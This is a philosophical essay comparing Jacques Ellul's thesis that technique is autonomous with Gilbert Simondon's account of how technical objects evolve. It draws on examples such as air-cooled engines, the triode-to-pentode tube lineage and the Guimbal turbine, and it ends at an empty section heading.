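# Gilbert Simondon and Jacques Ellul on whether technology is autonomous

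## Ellul's claim in 1954 that technique is autonomous

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and historian of law at Bordeaux, argued in 1954 that modern methods of doing things efficiently had formed a whole that grows by its own rules and that nobody controls. Four years later the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) argued that machines evolve by an internal necessity, though each line of machines begins with a human invention.

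Both men come up in debates about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that the result shapes society. This view combines two claims, which the philosopher Andrew Feenberg names in *Democratic Rationalization*. "Unilinear progress" is the claim that technical development follows a single fixed sequence of necessary stages, and "determination by the base" is the claim that social institutions have to adapt to whatever the technology requires. A person can hold either without the other. Someone might think that engineers anywhere would have arrived at much the same railway, but that societies could organise themselves around it as they pleased. Someone else might think that money and politics gave the railway its form, but that everybody had to live by its timetable once it existed.

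Feenberg counts Ellul as a determinist on both points. Whether the label fits depends a good deal on what Ellul meant by "technique".

### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul's book was *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Technique, or the stake of the century"). John Wilkinson's English translation came out in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Samuel Matlack notes in The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* that this title encourages people to expect a book about technology. Ellul added a note to the English edition to prevent this misunderstanding. He wrote that technique "does not mean machines, technology, or this or that procedure", but "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", whatever area of life they belong to. The encyclopedia entry *Ellul, Jacques* includes the definition's parenthetical qualification that the efficiency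 is absolute only "for a given stage of development". The same entry reports that Ellul compared the word "technique" to "dog" rather than "spaniel", since it names the whole kind.

So a machine is one kind of technique among several. Ellul says little about machines because everyone already knows about them. In *The Sociology of Technique*, the sociologist Frank Elwell (2026) describes the three areas that interested Ellul more. Economic technique ranges from organising production to national planning. The technique of organisation covers firms, courts, government offices and armies, and Ellul remarks that an army's power depends on logistics at least as much as on weapons. Human technique is applied to people, and includes medicine, advertising, propaganda and teaching methods. Ellul thought that most of the important organisational techniques were in place before machines became widespread,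 and that they mattered more than machines did.

People have always had ways of doing things, which they learned from custom or found by instinct. In Ellul's account, a way of doing things becomes technique in the modern sense when somebody examines it, compares it with the alternatives and replaces it with the most efficient method. Matlack's example is the standardised school test, which needs hardly any machinery. Once a school system has adopted it, teachers and officials work on raising scores and lose sight of what the schooling is for.

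One early reviewer, a sociology professor whom Matlack quotes, complained that nobody could falsify Ellul's thesis because it was largely true by definition. The complaint has some merit because Ellul defines technique so widely. If law, administration and propaganda all count as technique, then "technique directs society" comes close to "society directs society". The complaint has less force against Ellul's account of how techniques multiply, because that account describes a process and could turn out to be wrong.

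### The steps of the argument

Ellul did not think that technique had always been autonomous. For most of history, he says, people confined it to a few areas of life and judged it by outside standards. Medieval Christians, for example, judged a method by religious criteria and not by its success. He dates the change to the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and gives five causes: a long accumulation of knowledge, a growing population, an economy both stable and adaptable, a general intention to exploit technical possibilities, and social plasticity, which he thought the most important. By plasticity he means that old taboos and groups such as the guild, the village and the extended family had weakened, so individuals could move to wherever they were needed for the new methods. These social causes make Ellul an odd sort of determinist. Feenberg describes determinism as resting on the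 assumption that one can explain the logic of technologies without reference to society, but Ellul refers to society throughout his account of how technique became autonomous.

In the book's second chapter, Ellul lists seven characteristics of modern technique. He sets aside rationality and artificiality as familiar. The other five are automatism, self-augmentation, wholeness (all techniques share a common character), universalism (they spread to every country) and autonomy. Ellul bases his argument for autonomy mainly on automatism and self-augmentation.

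Ellul uses the term "automatism" to mean that the most efficient method is adopted without anyone really choosing it. Suppose engineers have measured two methods for the same job and one gives plainly better results. The person in charge formally decides to adopt the better one, but Ellul thinks they are only registering the result, just as nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. He thinks the mere fact that something is technically possible can have the same effect. In his account of how industry and the military took up automation, the technical possibility came first and the economic and political reasons came later.

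The weak point here is the phrase "for the same job". Feenberg draws on work by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker on the early bicycle, which began as two different machines. One was unstable but had the high front wheel that riders then needed for speed. The other had wheels of equal size and was safer but duller. Neither was more efficient until people had decided whether a bicycle was for racing or for getting about, and they could not decide that by measurement. Ellul's automatism describes the choice of technique well once the purpose is fixed. He would say that in modern societies it nearly always is, since everyone has agreed to want more speed, output or power, but that is a further claim about what people want and needs its own evidence.

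Self-augmentation is Ellul's claim that techniques combine to produce further techniques, and that individual inventors matter little. He states it as two laws: within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically rather than arithmetically. His example is the internal combustion engine, which made the car and the submarine possible, though only in combination with other techniques. A car also needs a chassis, tyres and refined fuel, and the early submarines that used such engines ran on them at the surface and on batteries and electric motors underwater. The engine opened up several fields at once because other techniques already existed for it to combine with. The car in turn required techniques that are not machines, such as traffic engineering and driver licensing.

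Ellul argues without arithmetic that technical progress is geometric. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the combinations that somebody might try, though most of them will be useless. For progress to be geometric, each technique has to lead on average to a steady number *r* of new ones, with *r* greater than one. Successive generations then number *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on. If the engine leads to two techniques, each of those leads to two more, and the pattern continues, the tenth generation contains 1,024. If *r* falls below one, the growth eventually stops. Ellul doesn't try to measure *r*. His conclusion was nonetheless common. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), calls it "not at all unusual" and quotes Donald Schon, who thought that science and technology had both grown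 exponentially for a century or two.

Ellul grants that someone still has to make the combinations, but says it hardly matters who: "literally anyone can do the job, provided he is trained to it." His evidence is that the same invention often has more than one inventor. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, whom Winner sets beside Ellul, collected cases in which two or more people working separately reached the same result at about the same time, including the telegraph, photography and the periodic law of the elements. The telephone would have come from Bell or Gray in 1876, or from someone else within a year or two. The physicist Werner Heisenberg reasoned the same way after Hiroshima, saying that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so a few years later.

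Double inventions are good evidence that inventors are replaceable, but weaker evidence that technique drives itself, because the two inventors typically share much besides their technical starting point, including patrons, markets and an idea of what is worth inventing. Kroeber himself concluded that inventions are "culturally determined", and culture includes much more than existing techniques. Winner, who also finds Ellul's picture of discovery too orderly, restates self-augmentation as a conditional claim that technique will expand rapidly if people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, if every technical field has an organised social system, and if there are existing techniques to combine. The process then depends at every moment on people's willingness to go along with it, which Ellul believes they have.

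Ellul concludes that technique is autonomous, meaning that technique as a whole follows its own rules and is not steered by economics, politics or morals. Of morals he writes, "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation." To steer technique, a government or a church would need a standard other than efficiency and the means to enforce it. But in Ellul's history, those with power wanted what technique gave them. Capitalists backed it because it created wealth, and the state backed it because it increased the state's power. Governments now settle difficult questions by consulting technical experts, whose authority hardly anyone challenges. Ellul therefore calls technique "the prime mover of all the rest".

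This last step is the most open to doubt, because the claim that technique grows without anyone controlling it is separate from the claim that it imposes efficiency as a value on everybody. The philosophical paper *In and Out of Control* separates Ellul's theory of the essence of technique, which is about efficiency, from his theory of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. It rebuilds the theory of autonomy without the theory of essence and concludes that technique may well be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul describes, without prescribing any particular set of values. That seems logically right, since a process that nobody directs need not favor one set of values.

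In some cases, moral objections also seem to have prevailed over technique. Feenberg recalls the debate on the British Factory Bill of 1844, when mill owners treated child labour as a requirement of the machinery and predicted economic ruin if Parliament interfered. Parliament regulated it anyway, and children eventually left the factories without the predicted ruin. Work became more intensive, and children went to school and entered the labour market later, with more skill and discipline, which the designers of machinery soon came to rely on. A defender of Ellul could answer that mass schooling and intensified labour are themselves better techniques, so technique advanced after all. This answer is too easy, because if child labour and its abolition both count as technical progress, it is hard to think of a reform that would count against the thesis.

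### The limits that Ellul set

Many attempts to refute Ellul cite a technology that a government banned or a research programme that it chose to fund. Winner thinks, persuasively, that these examples miss Ellul's point. Ellul never denied that the United States has a science policy that encourages some inquiries and not others. His claim concerns what he calls the ensemble, meaning all techniques taken together, and he says outright that his law of geometric progression holds only there. Barriers can stop the progress of any single technique, but for the technical phenomenon "in its ensemble", "a limitless progress is open". Blocking one line of work leaves all the others free to grow and combine. In a later book, he made clear that he did not consider even this absolute.

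For this to be literally true, the ensemble has to be more than the sum of its parts. Ellul shares this premise with Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, though he sets it out in his foreword to the American edition without mentioning Durkheim. Durkheim held that individuals form a social system with characteristics of its own. His best-known example was suicide. Each suicide is an individual's act, done for individual reasons, but the suicide rate is a fact about a society, and Durkheim looked for its causes in other facts about that society rather than in anyone's state of mind. Ellul treats the growth of technique in the same way, and says in the foreword that he believes in "a collective reality, which is independent of the individuals".

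A reader can accept this as a method, a decision to study rates rather than biographies, without accepting that anything compels anybody. Ellul writes that he does not deny the existence of "individual action or of some inner sphere of freedom", only that these can be seen at the most general level of analysis, which is still a point about method. But he goes on to say that the individual's acts and ideas "do not here and now" influence social, political or economic mechanisms. That is a claim about causes, and choosing a level of analysis cannot establish it.

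Ellul still holds that people choose constantly, for example which project to fund, which job to take, or whether to work on the bomb. He denies that such choices, as people now make them, add up to control over technique as a whole. Even this denial is part of a conditional forecast. In the foreword he calls the book's picture of the future an extrapolation that is never more than probable and that events may prove false. He says things will go as he describes "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself", or if nothing else decisive and unpredictable intervenes. He names three things that could upset the forecast: a general war, an intervention by God, and a growing number of people who see the threat and resolve to assert their freedom against it.

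The third seems to conflict with the statement that individual acts have no influence. The two are consistent if Ellul means "here and now" literally, since a large enough number of individuals might later do what they cannot do at present. He does not explain how this change would happen. According to Matlack, he came closest to a proposal in later essays that call for an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do.

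## Simondon's account in 1958 of how machines evolve

Simondon began with single machines and looked at how their parts work together, whereas Ellul wrote about technique in general. Simondon wrote *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) as the complementary thesis for his doctorate. According to Monoskop's *Gilbert Simondon*, he began it in 1954, the year Ellul's book appeared.

Simondon calls a machine or a component a "technical object" when he considers how it works and how it came to be. He thinks that sorting machines by their use hides both. Steam engines and spring-driven engines are both called "engines", but a spring-driven engine works more like a crossbow, and an electric clock has more in common with a doorbell than with a pendulum clock. Usefulness is also a poor guide to which machine descends from which. The car engine of 1956 is a descendant of the engine of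 1910, yet the older one tolerated overheating better, and old car engines went on running reliably in fishing boats. For Simondon, the later engine is a descendant because of how its parts depend on one another.

### Concretization in the engine

In the book's first chapter, *Genesis of the Technical Object*, Simondon uses "concretization" for the process by which the parts of a technical object come to serve several functions at once and form one coherent system. "Concrete" here has its old sense of "grown together". The opposite is an "abstract" machine, in which each part does one job and the designer tries to stop the parts from disturbing each other. He compares the parts of an early engine to people who work together, each in turn, without knowing one another.

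Simondon's simplest example is the cooling fins on an air-cooled engine. The cylinder head, which closes the top of the cylinder, gets very hot and has to withstand the pressure of the burning gas. In the first engines, builders in effect added fins to a head that was already mechanically complete, and the fins only shed heat. In later engines, the fins also act as ribs that keep the head from bending under the pressure. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of the same rigidity, and thin metal passes heat to the air more easily than thick metal. The fins therefore improve cooling both through their own surface and by allowing a thinner head.

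Simondon insists that this is not a compromise, since each function helps the other. He admits that a small conflict remains, because the best position for stiffening the head is not always the best for catching the air. He defines progress as the gradual reduction of such conflicts. By this standard, an air-cooled engine is more concrete than a water-cooled one. The air-cooled engine is cooled just by running, whereas the other depends on a pump, and if the pump fails, the water protects the engine for only a few minutes. A car maker can accept that, but an aircraft builder has to save weight and avoid breakdowns. Simondon never quantifies his standard, so ranking two machines with different faults requires judgement.

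### From the triode to the pentode

The chapter's most detailed example is the electronic tube, which amplified signals in radios before transistors did. The triode, which the American inventor Lee de Forest built, has three electrodes in a vacuum. A heated cathode gives off electrons, an anode at a positive voltage collects them, and a wire grid between the two controls the flow. The tube amplifies because a small change in the grid's voltage produces a large change in the current.

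The tube's grid and anode, two pieces of metal close together, act as a capacitor, which passes part of the amplified signal back to the grid. If enough of the signal returns, the tube begins to oscillate on its own, much as a loudspeaker howls when a microphone is too close. Engineers first cancelled this effect with circuitry outside the tube, but the capacitance remained. Then they put a screen, in effect a second grid, between the control grid and the anode.

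The screen blocked the coupling, but the electrons had to pass through it to reach the anode. They did so properly only if the screen's voltage lay between those of the grid and the anode, and at such a voltage the screen also accelerated them. Because the screen's voltage stayed fixed, it kept pulling the electrons steadily even when the anode's voltage dropped. Amplification rose to about 200, far more than a triode could give. The designers had wanted only a shield and had not planned for the screen to accelerate electrons. Simondon writes that such functions "impose themselves by themselves", and this is perhaps his best evidence that a machine's development has a logic of its own.

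The new tube, the tetrode, had a new fault. Electrons that hit the anode knocked other electrons out of it, an effect called secondary emission. In a triode these would mostly have fallen back onto the anode, the only strongly positive electrode nearby, but in the tetrode the same positive voltage that made the screen so useful also drew them in. The Dutch engineer Bernard Tellegen added a third grid, with a wide mesh, between the screen and the anode, and kept it at about the cathode's voltage. Fast electrons heading for the anode pass through this grid, but it turns back the slow ones that come off the anode. This five-electrode tube is called the pentode.

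Engineers found another remedy for the same fault. When they aligned the wires of the screen with those of the control grid, the electrons travelled in concentrated beams and secondary emission fell sharply, without a third grid. Simondon considers this version more concrete than the pentode because an existing part takes on the extra function. The two remedies also show the limits of the necessity he describes. The tube's working principle and the demand for more amplification determined what would go wrong next, but not which remedy engineers would choose, and that demand came from people who wanted better radios.

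Simondon thinks that a line of machines advances in distinct steps rather than by steady small gains. In the Crookes tube, an early source of X-rays, a thin gas supplied the electrons, but its molecules then got in their way as they sped up. The Coolidge tube removed this conflict by drawing electrons from a hot filament in a vacuum. Later builders made the anode spin to spread the beam's heat. That allowed more power, but if the anode stops turning, the beam melts it almost at once, so the tube needs safety relays. Simondon counts the Coolidge tube as a real step and the spinning anode as a minor improvement. He adds that such an improvement might even distract engineers from the underlying fault, which is that only about one per cent of the electrons' energy becomes X-rays.

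### Few types, endless needs

To show that this necessity is general, Simondon points out that technical types are few although human needs are endless. Some outside influences favour standard parts, but he thinks the pressure to make different models for different buyers is at least as strong. He concludes that machines must settle into a few types because of something in the machines themselves. He therefore argues that a machine had to reach a stable form before anyone could build a production line for it, which reverses the usual view that the production line made machines standard.

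This changes the relation between machines and their users. A craftsman's product is still loosely organised, so it can be made to fit the customer's wishes. An industrial object is more coherent than the customer's wishes, and the customer's needs "mold themselves onto the industrial technical object", which gains the power to shape a civilisation. Someone who orders a customised car, for example, gets the standard engine and chassis with different trim. Here Simondon comes close to the determinist claim that society adapts to technology.

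Simondon grants that economic causes matter and that they often favor the same changes as technical ones, since a more coherent machine tends to use less material and less fuel. But he thinks technical causes predominate, because progress is most active where they outweigh economic ones, as in aviation and military equipment. The car is his example of a machine that fashion has held back. Manufacturers removed the starting crank and advertised this as a simplification, though it left the driver entirely dependent on the battery.

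These examples support Simondon less than he supposes. Aviation and weapons advanced quickly partly because governments were willing to pay for performance, and their reasons were political. The car suggests that buyers' tastes can keep one of the most common machines in the world off its supposed path for a long time. Simondon also doesn't count technical types, and the number depends on how finely one sorts them. He relies on well-chosen series of machines, and Schmidgen (2012), in *Machine Cinematography*, considers the photographs in the book's appendix decisive for this part of the argument. A series of tubes can show that tubes developed in this way, but it isn't enough to show that machines in general do.

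### Invention at the start of each lineage

Simondon says that the evolution of technical objects is necessary but "not automatic". The conflicts inside an abstract machine give engineers a reason to change it, but engineers still have to make the change. To combine several functions in one part, the engineer must "consciously" give it features that suit everything that will happen to it in operation, including unwanted effects. This requires broad scientific knowledge of heat, forces and electricity. Since such knowledge is never complete, no machine becomes completely concrete, except perhaps by a rare accident.

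Human thought matters even more at the start of a technical lineage, a series of objects that develop one working principle. Simondon writes that each lineage begins with "a definite act of invention". The tubes go back to the diode, which has only a cathode and an anode. Physicists already knew that a current could cross a gas between two electrodes in either direction. In the diode, the hot cathode gives off electrons and the cold anode can only receive them, so current flows one way. Simondon calls this combination an absolute beginning.

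He also writes that nobody knew of this emission of electrons before the diode, which isn't quite right. Thomas Edison had noticed a current from a heated lamp filament in the early 1880s, about twenty years before the English engineer John Ambrose Fleming built his valve. If anything, the correction supports Simondon's account, because it shows that people could know of the phenomenon long before anybody used it to make a one-way valve.

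His other case is the gas engine. It took over the cylinder, piston and valves of the steam engine, but it burned its fuel inside the cylinder, whereas the steam engine had a separate fire and boiler. Later engines developed this principle. In a petrol engine, compression heats the mixture of fuel and air, which is a nuisance because the mixture may detonate. A diesel engine compresses air alone and injects the fuel when the air is hottest, so the heat that was a nuisance in the petrol engine ignites the fuel. Simondon treats the diesel as a more concrete member of the same family rather than the start of a new one.

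An act of invention in this sense does not require an irreplaceable inventor, so the double inventions that Ellul relied on are not evidence against it. Simondon says that nobody could have conceived the Coolidge tube before the discovery that hot metal gives off electrons. The French education ministry's site Éduscol attributes a stronger view to him, that an individual, never a group, invents technical objects. The diode and the gas engine do not establish this, because they show only that something new entered the series at a certain point, not how many people it took.

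### The Guimbal turbine

In his second chapter, Simondon describes a machine that could not work until it was complete. The French engineer Jean Guimbal placed a hydroelectric generator inside the water pipe, next to the turbine that drives it. A generator small enough to fit there would normally burn out because it could not get rid of its heat. Guimbal enclosed the generator in a casing filled with pressurized oil. The oil lubricates the generator, insulates it electrically and carries its heat to the casing, while the pressure keeps the water out. The water turns the turbine and carries the heat away from the casing.

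Simondon calls such surroundings, part natural and part technical, a techno-geographic milieu. The invention creates them and needs them in order to work. Guimbal's generator can be small enough for the pipe only if the water cools it, and the water can cool it only if it is already in the pipe. An engineer making small changes to an ordinary generator in the open air would have had no reason to arrive at this design, so someone had to picture the finished arrangement and work back to the parts.

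*Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)* (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023), a collection of texts for teachers, includes the passage in which Simondon generalises the point. He says that only human intelligence makes a techno-geographic milieu possible, because it requires an inventive anticipation that exists neither in nature nor in existing technical objects. He compares the object to a vault, which is stable only when it is finished. In the same passage he denies that progress moves in a direction fixed in advance, so it is hard to attribute to him the other determinist claim, that technology develops in a single fixed sequence.

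The comparison with the vault has a limit, though. Builders hold up an unfinished vault with a wooden frame, and many machines had something equivalent in earlier versions that each worked well enough. Fins were useful for cooling the engine before they also stiffened it. Simondon also likens the process to the appearance of a new organ in evolution, but organs that depend on one another evolved without anybody's foresight. So his argument seems right about a leap like Guimbal's, but weaker for changes that engineers could reach by trial and error. His wording at the end of the first chapter allows for this, since he writes that physical causes could not have produced concretization "in the majority of cases" without an end that living people had thought out.

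### The myth of the robot

If machines depend on people in this way, it is a mistake to think they have purposes of their own. In the introduction to the book, Simondon says that the robot does not exist and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. By "robot" he means the imaginary double of a human being, with a will that might turn against its makers. He remarks that an educated person would not attribute good or bad intentions to the figures in a painting, but the same person talks of machines that threaten humanity. He thinks modern culture holds two incompatible views of machines, treating them as mere useful matter and also as slaves who may rebel.

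In a note to his main thesis, reprinted in Alombert's *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (2024), Simondon grants machines only a "relative, limited" autonomy. He argues that an ignorant slave can revolt, while the best calculating machine can only break down. To revolt is to change one's ends, whereas a self-regulating machine adjusts its behaviour to an end that somebody else has set. Simondon supports this by claiming that a machine's structure determines in advance what kind of information it can take in, which is a fair description of 1950s calculators. This does not refute Ellul, who attributed autonomy to the whole body of techniques and did not suppose that any machine had a will.

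Simondon also objects to admirers of machines who assume that the more automatic a machine is, the more perfect it is, and who imagine all machines eventually joined into one. He considers full automatism a fairly low grade of technical perfection, because making a machine automatic means giving up many of its possible functions and uses. He says that the significance of automation is more economic or social than technical. If so, a factory owner who automates everything may have good commercial reasons, but cannot claim that technical progress simply requires it.

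Simondon thinks the better machine keeps a "margin of indetermination", a range within which outside information can alter what it does. His example is the programmable calculating machine, which could extract cube roots or translate a simple text, depending on how someone set it up. Such machines can work together in an ensemble, by which he means a group of machines such as a workshop, whereas Ellul uses the word for all techniques taken together. The machines need a person to interpret each to the others, as an orchestra needs a conductor. A conductor sets the tempo but also responds to how the musicians play, so the comparison places people among the machines rather than above them as overseers.

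### Technical culture as the remedy

Simondon thought few people could play that part, because few understood machines. He considered this ignorance the most powerful cause of alienation in the modern world, and he blamed it on culture rather than on the machines. A worker who repeats the same movements at one machine every day stops noticing how it works. An owner sees its costs and output, and a scientist tends to see only the application of a theory.

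His remedy was technical culture, a general education in how technical objects work and develop. He wanted a new kind of specialist, the "mechanologist", alongside the psychologist and the sociologist. He also wanted schools to teach everyone the basic patterns of machines, so that children would know what self-regulation is just as they know mathematical theorems. According to *Introduction to Simondon*, in *Radical Philosophy*, he feared that if only technocrats and cultural conservatives managed technical change, society would either adapt to it passively or react against it on ideological grounds.

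One objection is that a worker may understand a machine perfectly and still have no say over it. Simondon saw part of this difficulty. In a later chapter that Crevoisier and Widmaier excerpt, he accepts that the economic alienation Marx described is real, but suggests that it may be one form of a more basic alienation, in which workers start and serve an operation that goes on without them. Ownership alone would not fix that, so he looks for an economic arrangement in which the person who uses a machine also owns, chooses and maintains it. He does not explain how a society would get there.

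Maintenance in turn depends on how manufacturers design the object. In a 1960–61 course, Simondon distinguished "closed" objects, which are complete on the day of sale and can only deteriorate from then on, from "open" ones, which people can keep repairing and renewing. He said a locomotive outlasts a car because its builders expect workshops to take it apart regularly and repair it piece by piece.

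## Ellul's use of Simondon in 1977

Ellul thought that Simondon had helped to prove his case. In 1977 he returned to the subject with *Le Système technicien*, arguing that techniques no longer just dominated society but had joined into a single system, with computers carrying information between the parts. Ellul (1980), in *The Technological System*, the English translation, opens the chapter on autonomy with the statement that Simondon "strikingly demonstrated the autonomous character of technology". ("Technology" here translates *technique*.)

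Ellul's use of Simondon is surprising, because Simondon had written about engines and radio tubes, traced each lineage of machines to an invention, and dismissed the idea of a machine with a will of its own. Ellul borrows from him on the surroundings of a machine, on science and on economics. He mostly quotes Simondon accurately, but his conclusions go further than the quotations support.

### A machine that creates its own surroundings

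Ellul describes concretization as an inventive "schema" that stays the same beneath a machine's changes. This differs somewhat from Simondon's meaning, which is the process of change itself. In Simondon's account, the "technical essence" of a lineage stays the same. Petrol and diesel engines, for example, both burn fuel inside the cylinder. Simondon says that an act of invention creates this essence, so if something stable does persist beneath the changes, somebody invented it.

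Ellul then quotes from Simondon's discussion of the Guimbal turbine, whose generator can sit inside a water pipe only because the water carries away its heat. The quotation begins with Simondon's remark that such a machine depends on a milieu "that exists only virtually before the invention". After an ellipsis, it resumes with his conclusion that the object is its own condition, since it produces the surroundings it needs. In the words Ellul cut, Simondon says that invention happens because a leap takes place, and that the relation the leap sets up within the new milieu justifies the leap. He then credits human intelligence with the foresight this requires.

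The cut is not dishonest, because "invention" appears twice in the part Ellul kept. But the words he cut help explain how a machine can be its own condition: an engineer pictures the finished arrangement and works back to the parts. Without those words, the passage reads as if the machine had created itself.

Creating a milieu also does not make a machine independent. Such a machine may depend on its surroundings more than other machines depend on theirs. Ellul follows the quotation with remarks by the economist Ben Seligman, who thought that machines were acquiring a certain independence and that technology now dominated its environment. Guimbal's generator does neither, since it needs moving water around it whenever it runs, whereas an ordinary generator can run in many kinds of places.

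### If science stopped

Simondon wrote that technical objects would continue to progress "even if the sciences were to stop progressing for a time". Ellul quoted the sentence correctly but introduced it as showing that technique could go on developing "for a long, long while" without basic research. Simondon's "for a time" describes the pause in science, and he gave no estimate of how long technical progress could continue without scientific progress.

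He had in mind the progress engineers make by working on conflicts within a device, such as an engine or a vacuum tube. They can often do this with what they already know. Adding the extra grids in the tetrode and the pentode, for example, took skill and patience but no discovery as basic as the emission of electrons from hot metal. To this extent Ellul is right that technical work has problems of its own and does not simply apply the latest science.

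A few pages later, however, Simondon writes that concretization depends on narrowing the gap between the sciences and technology, since engineers need science to predict how the parts will affect one another. Industry could make winches and hydraulic presses early on because classical mechanics covers nearly everything that matters in them. Nobody could have manufactured a heat engine industrially in the seventeenth century. Simondon explains that Newcomen's steam engine was the first that industry produced because it used only the condensation of steam, which scientists already understood. Electrostatic generators remained close to craft work almost until his own time because nobody had rigorously studied how the charges in them move. By this account, if science halted, engineers could keep making progress for a while with existing knowledge, but it would become harder as they used that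 knowledge up.

Ellul doesn't really believe that technique is independent of science. He calls that view "impossible to support" when he finds it in the historian Alexandre Koyré, and he stresses that modern scientists cannot experiment without the instruments technique provides. If each depends on the other this much, neither looks autonomous. Ellul could reply that science has itself become part of technique, but then he can't use Simondon's sentence, which depends on the two being different things.

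### Technical and economic causes

On economics, Ellul quotes Simondon as saying that economic and technical demands converge, but that the technical ones seem to predominate in technical evolution. Ellul again omits the words in which Simondon explains what he means by a technical demand, which is that the object must not destroy itself and must keep working stably for as long as possible. Such a demand applies to an engine or a tube, and doesn't establish whether a government or a firm can steer technical development, which is what Ellul's thesis is about.

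Ellul correctly reports that Simondon thought progress was fastest where technical conditions override economic ones, and that he considered economic causes "not pure" because people's tastes interfere with them. But he does not mention that Simondon's examples were aviation and military equipment, or that Simondon next described the car as a machine that fashion and advertising had held back. Ellul concludes that the "pure" character of technique is to some extent what makes it autonomous. Simondon's account implies, though, that a field's purity depends partly on who is buying, because buyers' tastes affect the machines themselves. Their demands make the car heavier, raise its centre of gravity and spoil the airflow over its body, and its progress has to come from aircraft, ships and lorries.

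Ellul also takes trade figures as a sign that technique drives the economy. In 1967, American exports rose by 4 per cent on average, but by 58 per cent for computers and 35 per cent for aeronautics. Governments had spent heavily in both fields, however. Ellul acknowledges that the state pays for a great deal of science, and puts the American federal government's share of basic research at 65 per cent. He answers that a state which does this becomes a technical agent itself, and that the demands of technical growth then determine what it does. That may be so in some cases, but the figures for exports and research spending cannot show whether technical growth directs the state or the reverse.

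Many of Simondon's other writings on the subject came out after his death in *Sur la technique* (2014), and Jean-Yves Chateau's introduction contains a distinction that would have helped Ellul. Internal necessity determines whether a machine can work, while whether anyone produces it depends on economic and social criteria, so a good technical object may never reach the market. Simondon can therefore say that technical causes predominate in how a machine evolves and still accept that money and taste determine which machines exist. Ellul needs technique to predominate in determining which machines exist as well.

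Simondon's view of commerce was, if anything, harsher by 1983. In an interview that year, he said technical objects are alienated mainly because manufacturers make them to be sold, at far more than they cost to produce. He claimed that the smooth finish of the body panels accounted for half the price of a car. He also complained that motorcycle makers changed the colours and the chrome every year, when they should have been developing brakes that act on both wheels at once.

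### From one machine to the whole system

Ellul moves from the single machine to technique as a whole in half a sentence. He writes that the passage on science gives the precise point of the technical object's autonomy "and thereby specifies technology itself". This step needs an argument, since what is true of every engine need not be true of all techniques taken together.

Elsewhere in the book, Ellul supplies much of a decent argument when he summarises Georges Seurat's comparison of old and new factories. In the old factory, groups of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one group did not affect the others. In the new one, a single large machine performs each stage and material flows continuously from one machine to the next, with no stocks to limit the effects of a breakdown. This closely resembles Simondon's contrast between the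 early engine, whose parts each did one job, and the later one, whose parts all affect each other.

When machines depend on each other this closely, each one limits what engineers can do with the rest. According to Elwell's *Technique and Control*, Ellul held that modifying one technology forces changes in many other objects and methods. Ellul also cites the environmentalist Edward Goldsmith, who observed that farmers who start using chemical fertilisers have to keep using them. A set of linked techniques could therefore be much harder to change than any one technique in it.

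But a system can resist change without developing by an internal logic like an engine's. Simondon had a reason to speak of necessity in single machines. If two functions of an engine conflict badly enough, the engine overheats or breaks, and the engineers know they have something to fix. Ellul describes the system of all techniques in nearly opposite terms, as clumsy and accumulating irrationalities. When something goes wrong, he says, people add a compensation and development continues as before. His example is housing that follows the most economical technical standards. Builders had kept putting it up for twenty years, although it was a social and psychological disaster.

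Simondon called machines like that abstract. By his standard, the system Ellul describes is less like a fully concrete machine than like the X-ray tube that needs safety relays in case its anode stops spinning. Such a system may still be out of control, but concretization cannot be the reason.

*Dossier Simondon PAF 2023* (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023) includes a passage in which Simondon says that people do less to govern machines that work together than to solve the problems of compatibility between them. Seurat's new factory fits this description rather well. Ellul himself notes that it cannot function without trained and responsible people, and that a strike or an act of sabotage would do immense damage. Close links between machines can thus give more power to the people who look after them.

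People can also reverse earlier technical choices. Simondon's example in the 1983 interview is the electrical transformer. Faraday gave his a ring shape in 1831, manufacturers adopted box-like forms around 1870 to 1880, and the ring came back when it was needed for high-fidelity sound and high efficiency. This counts only slightly against Ellul's law that technical progress is irreversible, since engineers went back to the ring because it worked better. Simondon's story about an engineer at Ford is a stronger objection. Ford had asked this man and others to study machines for wrapping tyres, and he replied that tyres did not need wrapping. He questioned the purpose and not just the method, which hardly anyone does in Ellul's account of how people adopt techniques. However, it is easier to stop wrapping tyres than to rebuild a power grid.

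Simondon did not draw Ellul's conclusion. Alombert's *Extraits Simondon 2 pour cours technique* (2024) includes Simondon's remark that a machine's limited autonomy does not make it truly separate from the person who builds it. In his 1960–61 course, he said that products acquire a kind of freedom once they leave their makers and enter society, but that this "does not mean autonomy".

### Autonomy as sovereignty

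Ellul complains that some readers took him to mean that technique is absolutely autonomous. He compares technique to a sovereign state, which is constrained by other states but is still not in the position of a colony or an occupied country. Technique likewise needs money, is set back by economic crises, and may even come to a halt when a government decides against it. But according to Ellul, the economy does not ever "determine, provoke, or dominate" technical progress. He also thinks that a government that defies a technical imperative will eventually ruin itself.

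The comparison with a sovereign state helps because it makes autonomy a matter of degree. But a state has a government that makes decisions, whereas Ellul says that the technical system has no intention and no objective and "merely rolls along". If nobody in the system decides anything, it is hard to see in what sense it is sovereign. The claim is then only a prediction that politics will lose any serious conflict with technique, and it needs cases to support it.

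Ellul gives the example of Peru, which in 1968 asked the Soviet Union for help mining copper at Cuajone. After a detailed study, the Soviet experts advised Peru to give the work to the Americans, because only the United States had the necessary technology. Ellul concludes that technical superiority matters, not ideology. But he also says that a country in this position can leave its riches in the ground, so technique determined who should mine the copper only if we assume that Peru wanted it mined.

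That is close to the kind of autonomy Simondon could accept. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, in *La technoscience*, describes it as physical constraints that do not depend on anyone's wishes. Someone still has to choose the purpose, but for a given purpose and surroundings, some arrangements work far better than others.

### Who corrects the system

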